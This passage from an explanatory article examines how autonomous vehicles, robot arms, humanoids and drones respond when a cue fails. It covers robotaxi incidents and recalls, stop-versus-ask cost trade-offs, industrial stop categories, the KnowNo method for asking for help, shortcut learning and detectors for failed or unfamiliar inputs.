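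In San Francisco, nearly all the stopped cars could drive on once the queue or the traffic cleared. The cars in Wuhan couldn't move, so each one was an obstacle until someone restored or removed it. China later halted new robotaxi permits, which limits how many more cars could be caught in a similar failure but doesn't affect the cars already allowed to operate.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

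The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan caused trouble by standing still, but on 2 October 2023 one run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, caused trouble by moving. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car, so the robotaxi began to pull over out of traffic, as it would after a minor collision. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). She was seriously injured.

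Pulling over is often a good response to a minor collision because it clears the road, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. The car's software had lost track of the pedestrian and chose its fallback based on that error. A fallback needs reliable information too, and the system's information may be at its worst when the fallback is used. It can't be treated as safe merely because the system uses it rarely and only when something has gone wrong.

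California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that the cars would stay still after a collision like this one. The UN rules of 2026 also require this. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Officers who disappear from view

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November 2026, one for junctions where a person directs the traffic and the other for closed freeway lanes. The company can correct this kind of defect with a software update, without bringing any car into a garage. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

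Waymo's recall over manually controlled junctions followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. According to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's recall notice, the defect was that a car that first stopped for an officer's hand signal might not stay stopped and could enter the junction without permission.

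Together, the two descriptions suggest that the car treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the instruction. A driver can act on whatever colour a traffic light shows now, but an officer's order to stop remains in force after the officer's arm drops or a lorry passes in front, until the officer waves the driver on. To follow such an order, a car has to remember it and recognise what would cancel it, rather than respond only to what it can see at each moment.

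A car that remembers the officer's order could wait at the junction indefinitely if the officer leaves without releasing it. It would then need another way to decide when to go, such as watching whether other drivers have started to follow the traffic light again, or asking remote assistance.

The recall covers software older than an update dated 17 September 2026, and Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November. If the September update contained the fix, that fix took seven weeks to reach every car. The filing came about two weeks later, so the defect was already fixed when the public learned of the recall.

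Waymo cars had failed to stay stopped before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software let the cars proceed even though the cue was still present. Waymo released an update in late 2025, but after numerous further incidents, NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether it had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

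### Closed lanes on the freeway

When a lane is closed, the painted lines still mark out an ordinary lane, but cones, signs or a police car override that cue. Waymo had trouble with such closures well before November. In July 2026 it filed an earlier recall because its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says this could happen because the car fails to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gives priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway.

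Those reasons call for different corrections. Better recognition of cones and signs would help when the car fails to detect a zone. If the car detects the zone but enters it to avoid a hazard it ranks higher, such as a fast vehicle approaching from behind, engineers would have to change its priorities or give it a third option, such as slowing down in its own lane.

The incidents continued after the July recall. According to Rivers, the new recall documents list eight involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none of them led to a collision or an injury. On 10 November, one of its cars came up behind police holding back traffic and tried to overtake them, briefly driving onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

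The police were running a rolling roadblock. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to clear a stretch of road ahead for debris removal or an accident. The lane markings and speed limit signs stay the same, but drivers who have never seen the manoeuvre generally work out that they should stay behind the patrol car. Hogan argues that much of driving depends on reading other people's intentions in this way, and that this is harder for robotaxis than following written rules.

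Written rules cover part of the problem, since traffic law ranks an officer's instructions above signs and signals. A programmer could also add a rule never to overtake a patrol car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights on. Hogan's point applies to improvised situations that nobody has listed, where a cautious default may be more useful than another rule. If a police car is moving strangely for no reason the system can identify, the robotaxi could slow down and stay behind it.

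California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars' repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States, and it was still working on a correction at the end of November. By limiting its cars to other roads in the meantime, Waymo has applied graceful degradation to a whole fleet. The cars keep working, but some trips take longer and others are no longer available.

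Reducing the operational design domain is crude but dependable, because the cars don't have to detect closed lanes. They only have to check against a map whether they are on a freeway. The method is less useful for manually controlled junctions, because an officer may start directing traffic at any junction in a city, and a company can't remove them all from its map.

### Counting the fallbacks that work

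A single well-documented case can establish a mechanism. Waymo's filing shows that a confirmation step can overload the people who do the confirming, and the Cruise investigation shows that a wrong belief about a collision can make a reasonable manoeuvre dangerous. One case can also reveal a dependence that a whole fleet shares. Human drivers misunderstand hand signals for different reasons and on different days, but when 4,488 cars run software with the same defect, they may all make the same mistake in the same situation. The company can then correct them all with one update.

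We can't tell from the published cases how often fallbacks fail. For example, the recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents, but the reports of the recall don't include the number of closed lanes Waymo's cars encountered in that period.

The blackout comes closest to providing a total, because Waymo published both the 7,000 successful crossings and the 1,593 stops. Their ratio still isn't a failure rate, because an unknown number of the stops had other causes, and a car that waited ten minutes at a dark light and then drove on may be counted in both figures.

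Crash statistics don't measure these failures either. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, the figure leaves out a robotaxi that stands in front of an ambulance for 40 minutes and the cars that stranded passengers in Wuhan, because none of them crashed.

Failures are also more likely than successes to become public. People have no reason to film or complain about a car that loses a camera and parks in a side street, but a car that blocks a fire engine ends up in the news and at a public hearing. The known cases probably make fallbacks look worse than they are on average, though a company that keeps its data private may also be hiding failures that nobody outside noticed.

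To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how often the cars lost a cue, what they did next, how long they took and where they ended up. Some relevant data already exist, because Waymo reports its fleet's stoppages to the California commission every quarter. But Waymo claims those figures are confidential, and it said in its filing that releasing the blackout numbers did not waive that claim.

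## When is stopping the safest response?

Stopping is safest when a machine stays stable once it halts, nobody needs the space it occupies, and the alternatives are riskier. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor usually meets these conditions. A car at a dark junction may not, and a two-legged robot or a drone can fall if it switches off.

### Comparing three responses

Suppose a car reaches a junction, sees no lit signal and is 99% sure that the power is out. It has three options, with these invented costs:

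- *Proceed*: it treats the junction as a four-way stop and crosses. If the light is in fact working, the crossing is wrong and costs 1,000.
- *Stop*: it halts in its lane short of the junction, where others can get round it, and gives up on crossing. This costs 5.
- *Ask*: it waits at the line for a remote helper to answer. This costs 0.05 per second, because the traffic behind can't get past.

The expected cost of proceeding is the chance of a wrong crossing multiplied by 1,000.

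| Situation | Proceed | Stop | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% sure, answer takes 10 seconds | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 99% sure, answer takes 10 minutes | 10 | 5 | 30 | Stop |
| 99.99% sure after a report of a regional outage, answer takes 10 minutes | 0.1 | 5 | 30 | Proceed |

If *p* is the car's estimate of the probability that the power is out and *t* is the wait for an answer in seconds, the expected loss is 1,000(1 − *p*) for proceeding and 0.05*t* for asking. Asking has a lower expected loss than stopping if the answer comes within 100 seconds. Proceeding has a lower expected loss than stopping once *p* exceeds 99.5%, and a lower expected loss than asking and waiting ten seconds once *p* exceeds 99.95%.

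A car programmed always to ask when unsure relies on a quick answer, which the cars in San Francisco could no longer count on once the queue of requests had grown. A time limit can protect the car. Suppose that 95% of answers take ten seconds and the rest take ten minutes, and that the car's penalty is 0.05 for each second of waiting and 5 for stopping. A car that waits as long as necessary has an average penalty of 1.975. One that gives up and stops after ten seconds without an answer has an average penalty of only 0.75.

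Evidence from outside the vehicle can change whether stopping is safest, but it has to be strong. To raise the car's confidence in a power cut from 99% to 99.99%, an outage report must be about 100 times as likely when the traffic light has lost power as when it hasn't. A live map from the electricity company might be that reliable, but a single social media post probably isn't.

The event that removes the cue may also cut off remote help. The San Francisco blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, so a car can't assume it will have a connection when a light goes dark.

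The penalty assigned to each outcome is a judgement. If the penalty for a wrong crossing is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the expected penalty for proceeding is 10 even at 99.99% confidence, so the car should stop if the penalty for stopping is lower than that. A company that sets the penalty for blocking a street too low will build cars that stop too readily.

#### When many cars stop at once

The cost of a stop also depends on how many other cars have stopped nearby. Suppose each additional stopped car adds 0.1 to the cost of every stop in the district. If *n* cars stop, each stop costs

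5 + 0.1(*n* − 1).

The fortieth car to stop incurs a loss of 8.9, which is less than the 10 it would incur by proceeding at 99% confidence. But its stop also adds 0.1 to the loss from each of the 39 other stops, raising the fleet's total loss by 12.8. The fleet would therefore do better if that car proceeded.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent. A fleet operator could count the stopped cars in each district and direct the rest away before they reach the jam.

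A car can also act to get more information. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that gently pushes an object to learn how it responds to force. Similarly, a car could edge forward to see whether a branch is hiding a lit lamp, as long as it stays out of the path of cross traffic.

### How industrial machines stop

Factory engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping, because the quickest way to remove power is not always the safest way to end a movement. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

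- *Category 0*: the machine cuts power to its motors immediately and comes to rest in an uncontrolled way.
- *Category 1*: the machine brakes under control, then cuts the power once it has stopped.
- *Category 2*: the machine brakes under control and keeps the power on, so it can hold its position.

The choice between a category 0 and a category 1 stop depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine does, according to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial control equipment. A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment working, since the controller doesn't have to manage the movement. A category 1 stop can be gentler and more precise, but the controller and motors must work for a moment longer.

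Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* describes how the company's robot arms use all three stop categories. Pressing the red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop. If a person interrupts the beams of a light curtain around the work area, the arm makes a category 2 stop and holds still under power. It can then resume automatically or wait for someone to reset it. If the arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault, it makes a category 0 or category 1 stop.

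Suppliers disagree about whether a category 2 stop is acceptable when someone is in danger. *Stop Category*, from the industrial sensor maker wenglor, says it is not and reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. Universal Robots allows people to approach an arm that is holding still under power, but its safety system keeps monitoring the standstill. The monitoring matters because a powered arm can move again if its controller fails. An arm without power can't drive itself into anyone, though it may still fall.

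Cutting a robot's power can be dangerous, mainly because of gravity. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that a burst hydraulic line can let a robot arm drop on a worker. A wheeled robot on a ramp can slide downhill. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a mobile robot whose emergency stop halts the drive motors but maintains their torque to prevent this.

### Robots that fall when the power goes

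A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can make a walking humanoid fall, and that the fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. An emergency stop that makes a fixed arm safe could therefore cause a humanoid to injure someone standing beside it.

Current humanoid robots average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report for a study group of the engineering body IEEE. Nearly all have hard shells. After a catastrophic failure, such a robot could trap a small child or a pet underneath it.

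Most robot safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards. A humanoid in mid-stride may be unable to stop this way, because it might have to take another step or swing an arm to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. Its software must then compare the risk of falling with the risk of moving, much as the car's software must at the dark junction.

It is also hard to state how reliable such a stop is. Engineers usually rate a protective function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour, which suits parts that fail at random, such as relays. But a humanoid can fall even when every part works, because whether it regains its balance depends on its posture, the floor and how hard someone pushed it. Prather and Keller prefer to measure how often the robot succeeds in a given situation. When they wrote in September 2025, no test methods existed to validate balance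 as a safety function. They propose one in which testers knock the robot off balance and record the impact forces, the recovery time and its final position.

#### Rules for balancing robots

The planned standard ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled types. Part of ISO's definition is that these robots could become unstable without power. Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which is helping to draft it. By mid-2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, with several rounds of review left. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

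The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't settle how a humanoid should stop in a home or shop. China is planning broader rules. In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 周 and 张 (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency that the industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. The ministry is still deciding whether to begin drafting them.

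Manufacturers are choosing their own safe positions. Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid in September 2026 designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and shortens any fall, so it is a better resting position than standing. But kneeling takes time, and the robot needs power and balance to do it.

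A humanoid also can't stop every time someone comes near. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise explains that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by keeping their distance and stopping when a person gets too close. A humanoid is useful because it can touch things, so a rule against contact would prevent much of its work. If a robot's camera fails while it is helping someone out of bed, letting go might hurt the person, and the safest response could be to hold on and lower them slowly.

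### Drones that lose their link

A drone in flight can't stay still indefinitely. If it loses its control link, it can typically hover and wait for the signal, return to its take-off point or land where it is. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, but it can circle.

Hovering, returning and landing have different requirements. A hovering drone needs to know its position, usually from satellites, to stay in place in wind. To return, it also needs a clear path and enough battery. Landing on the spot requires the least information, but there may be people, traffic or water below. If a drone loses satellite positioning as well as its control link, it may be unable to return, and it may drift while hovering unless it has another way to measure its movement, such as a downward camera.

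The battery also limits how long the drone can hover and still fly home. Suppose it has 20 minutes of power, needs six to fly home and keeps four in reserve. It can hover for ten minutes before it must leave. If it waits longer, the flight home cuts into the reserve, and eventually the drone can only land nearby.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable method of recovering a lost link, or of ending the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules requires the remote pilot to ensure that a small drone poses no undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason. Neither rule prescribes hovering, returning or landing in every case, so the pilot can choose a response that suits the place, for example by setting a return height above nearby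 buildings before take-off.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

A robot should ask for help often enough to prevent avoidable mistakes without overloading its helpers. Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or stop it from finishing the task. The robot therefore needs a threshold for asking. The confidence its model reports may be a poor guide, since language models can be confidently wrong.

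*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential way to set the threshold. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past cases into a rule for deciding which answers are still plausible.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

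1. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes four possible actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

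If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both pass a threshold of 0.2, so the robot asks which one. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl passes, and the robot goes ahead.

#### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from a calibration set of *N* past scenarios in which people have labelled the right option. For each, the software calculates

κ = 1 − (score of the right option),

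which is large when the model gave the right option a low score. The user chooses an acceptable error rate ε. The software sorts the values of κ from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that value is *q*, it keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − *q*.

With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, *q* is the 341st value. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the calibration set, its κ is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions. The right option survives if κ is no larger than *q*, so the chance of that is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues tightened the threshold slightly so that the promised rate would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

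Multi-step tasks need a further change because each action affects what the robot sees next. KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one case and uses the lowest score that any correct step received. Labelling 400 examples took about four hours for multi-step tasks and an hour and a half for single-step ones.

#### What the experiments found

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which appeared in its instructions. The simpler method keeps adding the highest-scoring options until their combined score passes a limit, which they tuned to match KnowNo's planning success. They set a target success rate of 75% and ran 50 trials per method.

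| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler method | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

In a kitchen test, a mobile robot using KnowNo completed 76% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. With a simpler method, it completed 75% and asked in 81%. Without help, it completed 51%.

A robot with a weaker model asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's PaLM-2L model with GPT-3.5, without running the physical robot, the planner still chose a right action in 87% of cases, but the share in which it needed help rose to 86%. Both models are now several generations old, but the result still matters for any fleet, because the method maintains its success rate by having people make up for the model's weaknesses. If an update made a fleet's model worse, the first sign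 might be a longer queue of requests for help.

#### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee assumes that the robot's description of the scene is right, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, that people answer correctly and that new scenarios resemble the calibration set. When a cue suddenly vanishes, the description may be wrong and the scenario may not resemble the calibration set. If the camera freezes and someone then removes the plastic bowl, the description still lists two bowls, and the robot may ask a question whose answer is already out of date. Engineers could add scenarios with missing cues to the calibration set, but the promised rate would then be an average over all the scenarios, and the robot could do worse whenever a cue was missing.

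KnowNo also limits how often errors happen, regardless of how serious they are. Putting a doughnut in the wrong place counts the same as putting a metal bowl in a microwave. It doesn't account for the wait either, so it would ask the same question whether the answer took ten seconds or ten minutes. A system could combine the two approaches by using conformal prediction to find the plausible actions, then comparing the expected loss from asking with that from stopping or choosing the least harmful action.

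Remote staff may also respond without being able to help. Smith speculates that, during the blackout, staff may have been able to reach the cars but not to recommend anything the cars' software would accept. The ability to reject advice protects a car from a helper's mistakes, but the car then needs a fallback for when it rejects every recommendation.

### Should stopping be the default?

The best argument for stopping by default is that it requires little evidence about the world. Carrying on is safe only if the substitute for the lost cue is good enough. In the dark junction example, one wrong crossing is as bad as 200 stops, so proceeding is better only if fewer than one crossing in 200 is wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would need about 600 representative crossings without an error. For a limit of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000. Testing the brakes is much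 easier than collecting that evidence for every cue that might disappear.

A default stop is also simple to operate. A robot arm's handheld control has a switch that a worker must hold in its middle position for the arm to move. According to Universal Robots, letting go in surprise or clenching in panic stops the arm, so the worker doesn't have to remember the right response. Stopping works well here because the arm is bolted down in a workspace that engineers have arranged around it.

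Stopping is less simple on a road. The car's software may be simple, but police, tow crews and other drivers have to deal with the stationary car. A stop in a live lane is also hard for the driver behind to predict, since most drivers don't expect the car ahead to halt for no visible reason. And a test with one car can't show what happens when 100 stop in the same district.

Critics of stopping by default argue that it causes rear-end crashes. The risk depends partly on how the car stops. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), two seconds apart, and the driver behind can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes equally hard, the driver behind has two seconds to react. If it brakes half as hard, the driver has almost four. Gentle braking therefore removes much of the danger while the car is slowing down, but not once it is stationary. A driver approaching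 at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 100 metres to stop, and may not see a stationary car that far ahead if it is just round a bend.

The other main objection is that stopped vehicles block ambulances and fire engines, as some did in San Francisco. This is a stronger objection to a default stop in cities, because the events that remove cues from many cars at once, such as earthquakes, floods and power cuts, also increase the need for emergency vehicles. These events aren't especially rare. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", since California often loses power.

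But the Cruise robotaxi would have done far less harm if it had stayed where it first stopped, and a blocked street is usually easier to put right than an injury. Carrying on is therefore easiest to justify when there is a well-tested rule for acting without the cue, as there is for dark traffic lights. A system has much less reason to trust a substitute for the cue when it doesn't know what has happened, especially after a collision.

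A default of stopping could still limit where and for how long the vehicle may stand. Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016 should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith thinks a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. Under that reading, a company couldn't claim Level 4 for a car that stops safely only when someone answers in time.

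## How can a system detect that a learned rule no longer applies?

A system can check its cues directly, measure how far its inputs differ from its training data, or look for signs of trouble in its policy's actions and internal activity. A direct check is usually the most dependable, but engineers can build one only for a cue they know the policy needs. They therefore have to find out what the policy relies on, which may not be what its designers intended.

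### Policies that learn the wrong cue

A neural network can learn to rely on any feature that predicts the right answer in its training data, even if that feature doesn't predict it elsewhere. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, a term associated with Geirhos and colleagues' *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Ordinary tests often miss shortcuts because their examples come from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut works on them too.

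A related problem affects imitation learning, in which a policy learns to predict what a human expert did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an imaginary car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the training images include the dashboard, a policy can predict braking from the light without learning that drivers brake for pedestrians. Such a policy treats an effect of braking as its cause. On the road, it does not brake until the light comes on, which happens only after it brakes.

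De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games, including Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They trained two policies with the same network design and the same demonstrations. One learned from the ordinary screen, and the other from a screen that also displayed a number for the previous action. Experts often repeat their last action, so the number helps to predict the next one. The policy with the number made better predictions on recorded expert play that neither policy had trained on, but it scored lower when the policies played the game themselves. The number now showed the policy's own last action, so copying it could prolong a mistake.

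Wang and colleagues found a similar result in a driving experiment, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. In a realistic video game, a policy that also received the car's recent positions predicted the expert's driving better than a policy without them, but it averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The counts varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this habit of repeating the last action the "copycat problem". In the similar "inertia problem", a driving policy that knows the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), researchers disagree about whether to call such cases causal confusion, and some blame feedback instead, because a policy's own actions can lead it into situations unlike its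 training data. Under either explanation, each known case has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

Causal confusion can lead engineers to monitor the wrong input. If they assume that the braking policy responds to pedestrians when it actually responds to a dashboard light, they will check that the view through the windscreen is clear. If the bulb then fails, the view will still pass the check, but the car won't brake.

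### Removing an input to see what changes

Engineers can look for a hidden dependence by masking part of the input and comparing the policy's actions. For component *k* of an observation *o*, the change is

Δₖ(*o*) = ‖π(*o*) − π(*o*₋ₖ)‖,

where *o*₋ₖ is the same observation with component *k* replaced by a neutral value, such as a grey patch. A large change suggests that the policy uses that component.

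A mask can also disturb the policy because the altered image looks strange. *See like a Robot* (2026) controls for this in a test of a robot policy that receives the 3D position of each visible point. Masking the target object and the robot lowered the policy's success at picking up and placing objects. Masks of the same size in an irrelevant place, or scattered at random, did less harm and left success at about 52%.

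A small change is harder to interpret because two cues may carry the same information, so that masking either one alone has no effect. For example, a car might follow the vehicle in front through a green light and need the light only when the road ahead is empty. Engineers would have to mask the cues together, and in many situations, to find this out.

#### Tests on robots that follow instructions

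In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked information inside two vision-language-action models while the models generated actions. They ran 200 simulated episodes for each of four task groups. The ranges below give the lowest and highest success rates among the groups.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Instruction blocked | Images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.5–99.5% | 39–99% | 0–4% |
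| OpenVLA | 58–75.5% | 0% | 1–44% |

The two models take the same kinds of input but depend on them differently, so a monitor designed for one may not suit the other. π0.5 may still have used its instructions, though, because the block applied only after the model had processed the images and text together. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) cites evidence that the model's image data can by then contain the location of the object named in the instruction.

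Training a second policy without the input can show how much the input improves performance. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot policy that never received instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that did. The scenes and tasks closely resembled those in training, so the policy could usually tell what to do from the image alone.

*APT* (2026) explains why training permits this. If *a* is the action, *v* the image and *ℓ* the instruction, the information that the instruction adds about the action is

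*I*(*a*; *ℓ* | *v*) = *H*(*a* | *v*) − *H*(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*),

where *H* measures uncertainty. If each scene in the training data almost always comes with the same instruction, *H*(*ℓ* | *v*) is close to zero. A policy that ignores the instruction can then fit the data almost as well as one that follows it. The dependence becomes visible only when someone gives a new instruction in a familiar scene. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a robot policy followed the visual cue when it conflicted with the instruction.

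A policy can respond to an instruction without understanding it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example in which the word "red" accompanied downward movements in training. When the experimenters moved the red object to the top, the word could still trigger a downward movement.

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, therefore test both whether a policy responds when it should and whether it stays steady when it should. They pair each input with edits that leave the correct action unchanged, such as an extra object out of the robot's way, and edits that change it, such as naming a different target. *R* is the average unwanted change in the policy's action, relative to the size of the correct action. *S* is the average share of the required change that the policy makes. With both limited to between 0 and 1, the score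 is

*GF* = 2*S*(1 − *R*) / (*S* + 1 − *R*).

A policy that ignores the input scores zero because it never makes a required change, even though it also avoids every unwanted one. A policy with *S* = 0.6 and *R* = 0.2 scores about 0.69.

After ordinary training on demonstrations, π0.5 scored 0.28 for visual edits, 0.24 for language edits and 0.19 for edits to its movements. In separate trials, an object near the wrist camera diverted it from its target 68% of the time. When its gripper closed on nothing, it lifted anyway 82% of the time, because a lift had always followed a closed gripper in the successful demonstrations. Adding distracting objects to the wrist images in training raised the visual score to 0.51 and cut the diversions to 36%, but left the empty lifts almost unchanged at 80%. The score therefore seems to identify particular weaknesses, so engineers can use it before release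 to choose which cues to monitor, but they need a separate detector to identify when a cue fails.

### Checking the cue directly

A timeout is the simplest detector. If the last reading arrived at time *t*₀ and the longest acceptable gap is *T*, the system raises an alarm when

*t* − *t*₀ > *T*.

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second sends one every 33 milliseconds. If the system raises an alarm after 100 milliseconds without a picture, it tolerates two missing pictures, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres before the alarm.

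A system can detect a frozen camera image, which a timeout would miss, by checking whether the image changes when other signals indicate that it should. For example, if the joint sensors show that a robot's wrist has moved 5 centimetres but the wrist camera's view is identical, the image is probably stale. Suh and colleagues' results suggest that this check is worth having, although they didn't test any detectors. When the wrist camera failed at the start of an episode, π0.5 was touching something other than its target in 19.5% of steps with a frozen image, compared with 1.4% with a black one.

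Two sensors that measure the same thing can reveal a wrong reading. If their readings are *z*₁ and *z*₂, with normal random errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂, the system can raise an alarm when

|*z*₁ − *z*₂| > 3√(σ₁² + σ₂²).

Suppose a walking robot has two gyroscopes, each with a typical error of 0.05 radians per second. The limit is then about 0.21. A constant error of 0.3 in one gyroscope, enough to stop the four-legged robot described earlier from walking, would therefore trigger the alarm. A shove would not, because both gyroscopes would register the turn. With two sensors, the system can detect a fault but not identify which sensor is faulty. A third lets it identify the faulty one by majority vote, unless the same fault affects two of them.

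A system can detect that a cue is missing by using a map that shows where to expect it. To a camera, a junction with dark traffic lights can look much like a junction with no lights. If the map shows lights there and the camera detects none lit, the lights may be out or hidden, or the map may be out of date. The car still has to work out which, but the mismatch indicates that its normal rule may not apply.

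Checks like these use few resources, and engineers can test each one by removing the cue. They work only for preconditions that engineers have anticipated and that the system can measure independently.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A novelty score measures how much an input differs from the policy's training data. It needs no examples of failure, so it can cover situations that nobody has listed.

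One method is to measure distance. A neural network turns each training image into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar lists into clusters. If φ(*o*) is the list for a new observation and *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ are the centres of the clusters, the novelty score is the distance to the nearest centre:

*s*(*o*) = minⱼ ‖φ(*o*) − *c*ⱼ‖.

Another method compares several models. If they trained on the same data but differ in other ways, they tend to agree on familiar inputs and diverge on strange ones. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act as many policies, each of which uses a different subset *G* of the inputs. Their disagreement score for an observation *X* is

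*D*(*X*) = average over *G* of KL(π_G(*X*), π_mix(*X*)),

where π_mix is the average of all the policies and KL measures how far one set of action probabilities is from another. De Haan and colleagues used the score to choose which situations to show an expert, but it could also serve as an alarm. In the dashboard example, a policy that uses only the windscreen view would brake for a pedestrian and one that uses only the dashboard light would not, so the disagreement would show that the two cues no longer matched.

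#### The FAIL-Detect experiments

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores, most of them novelty scores, in a system called FAIL-Detect. Their own score, logpZO, uses a model that learns to turn familiar observations into standard random noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to end up far from the centre of that noise, and logpZO is the squared distance from the centre.

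The alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, which KnowNo also uses to decide when to ask for help. Xu and colleagues used the scores from successful runs to set an upper limit for each moment of the task. The score of a new successful run under the same conditions has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of staying below the limit throughout.

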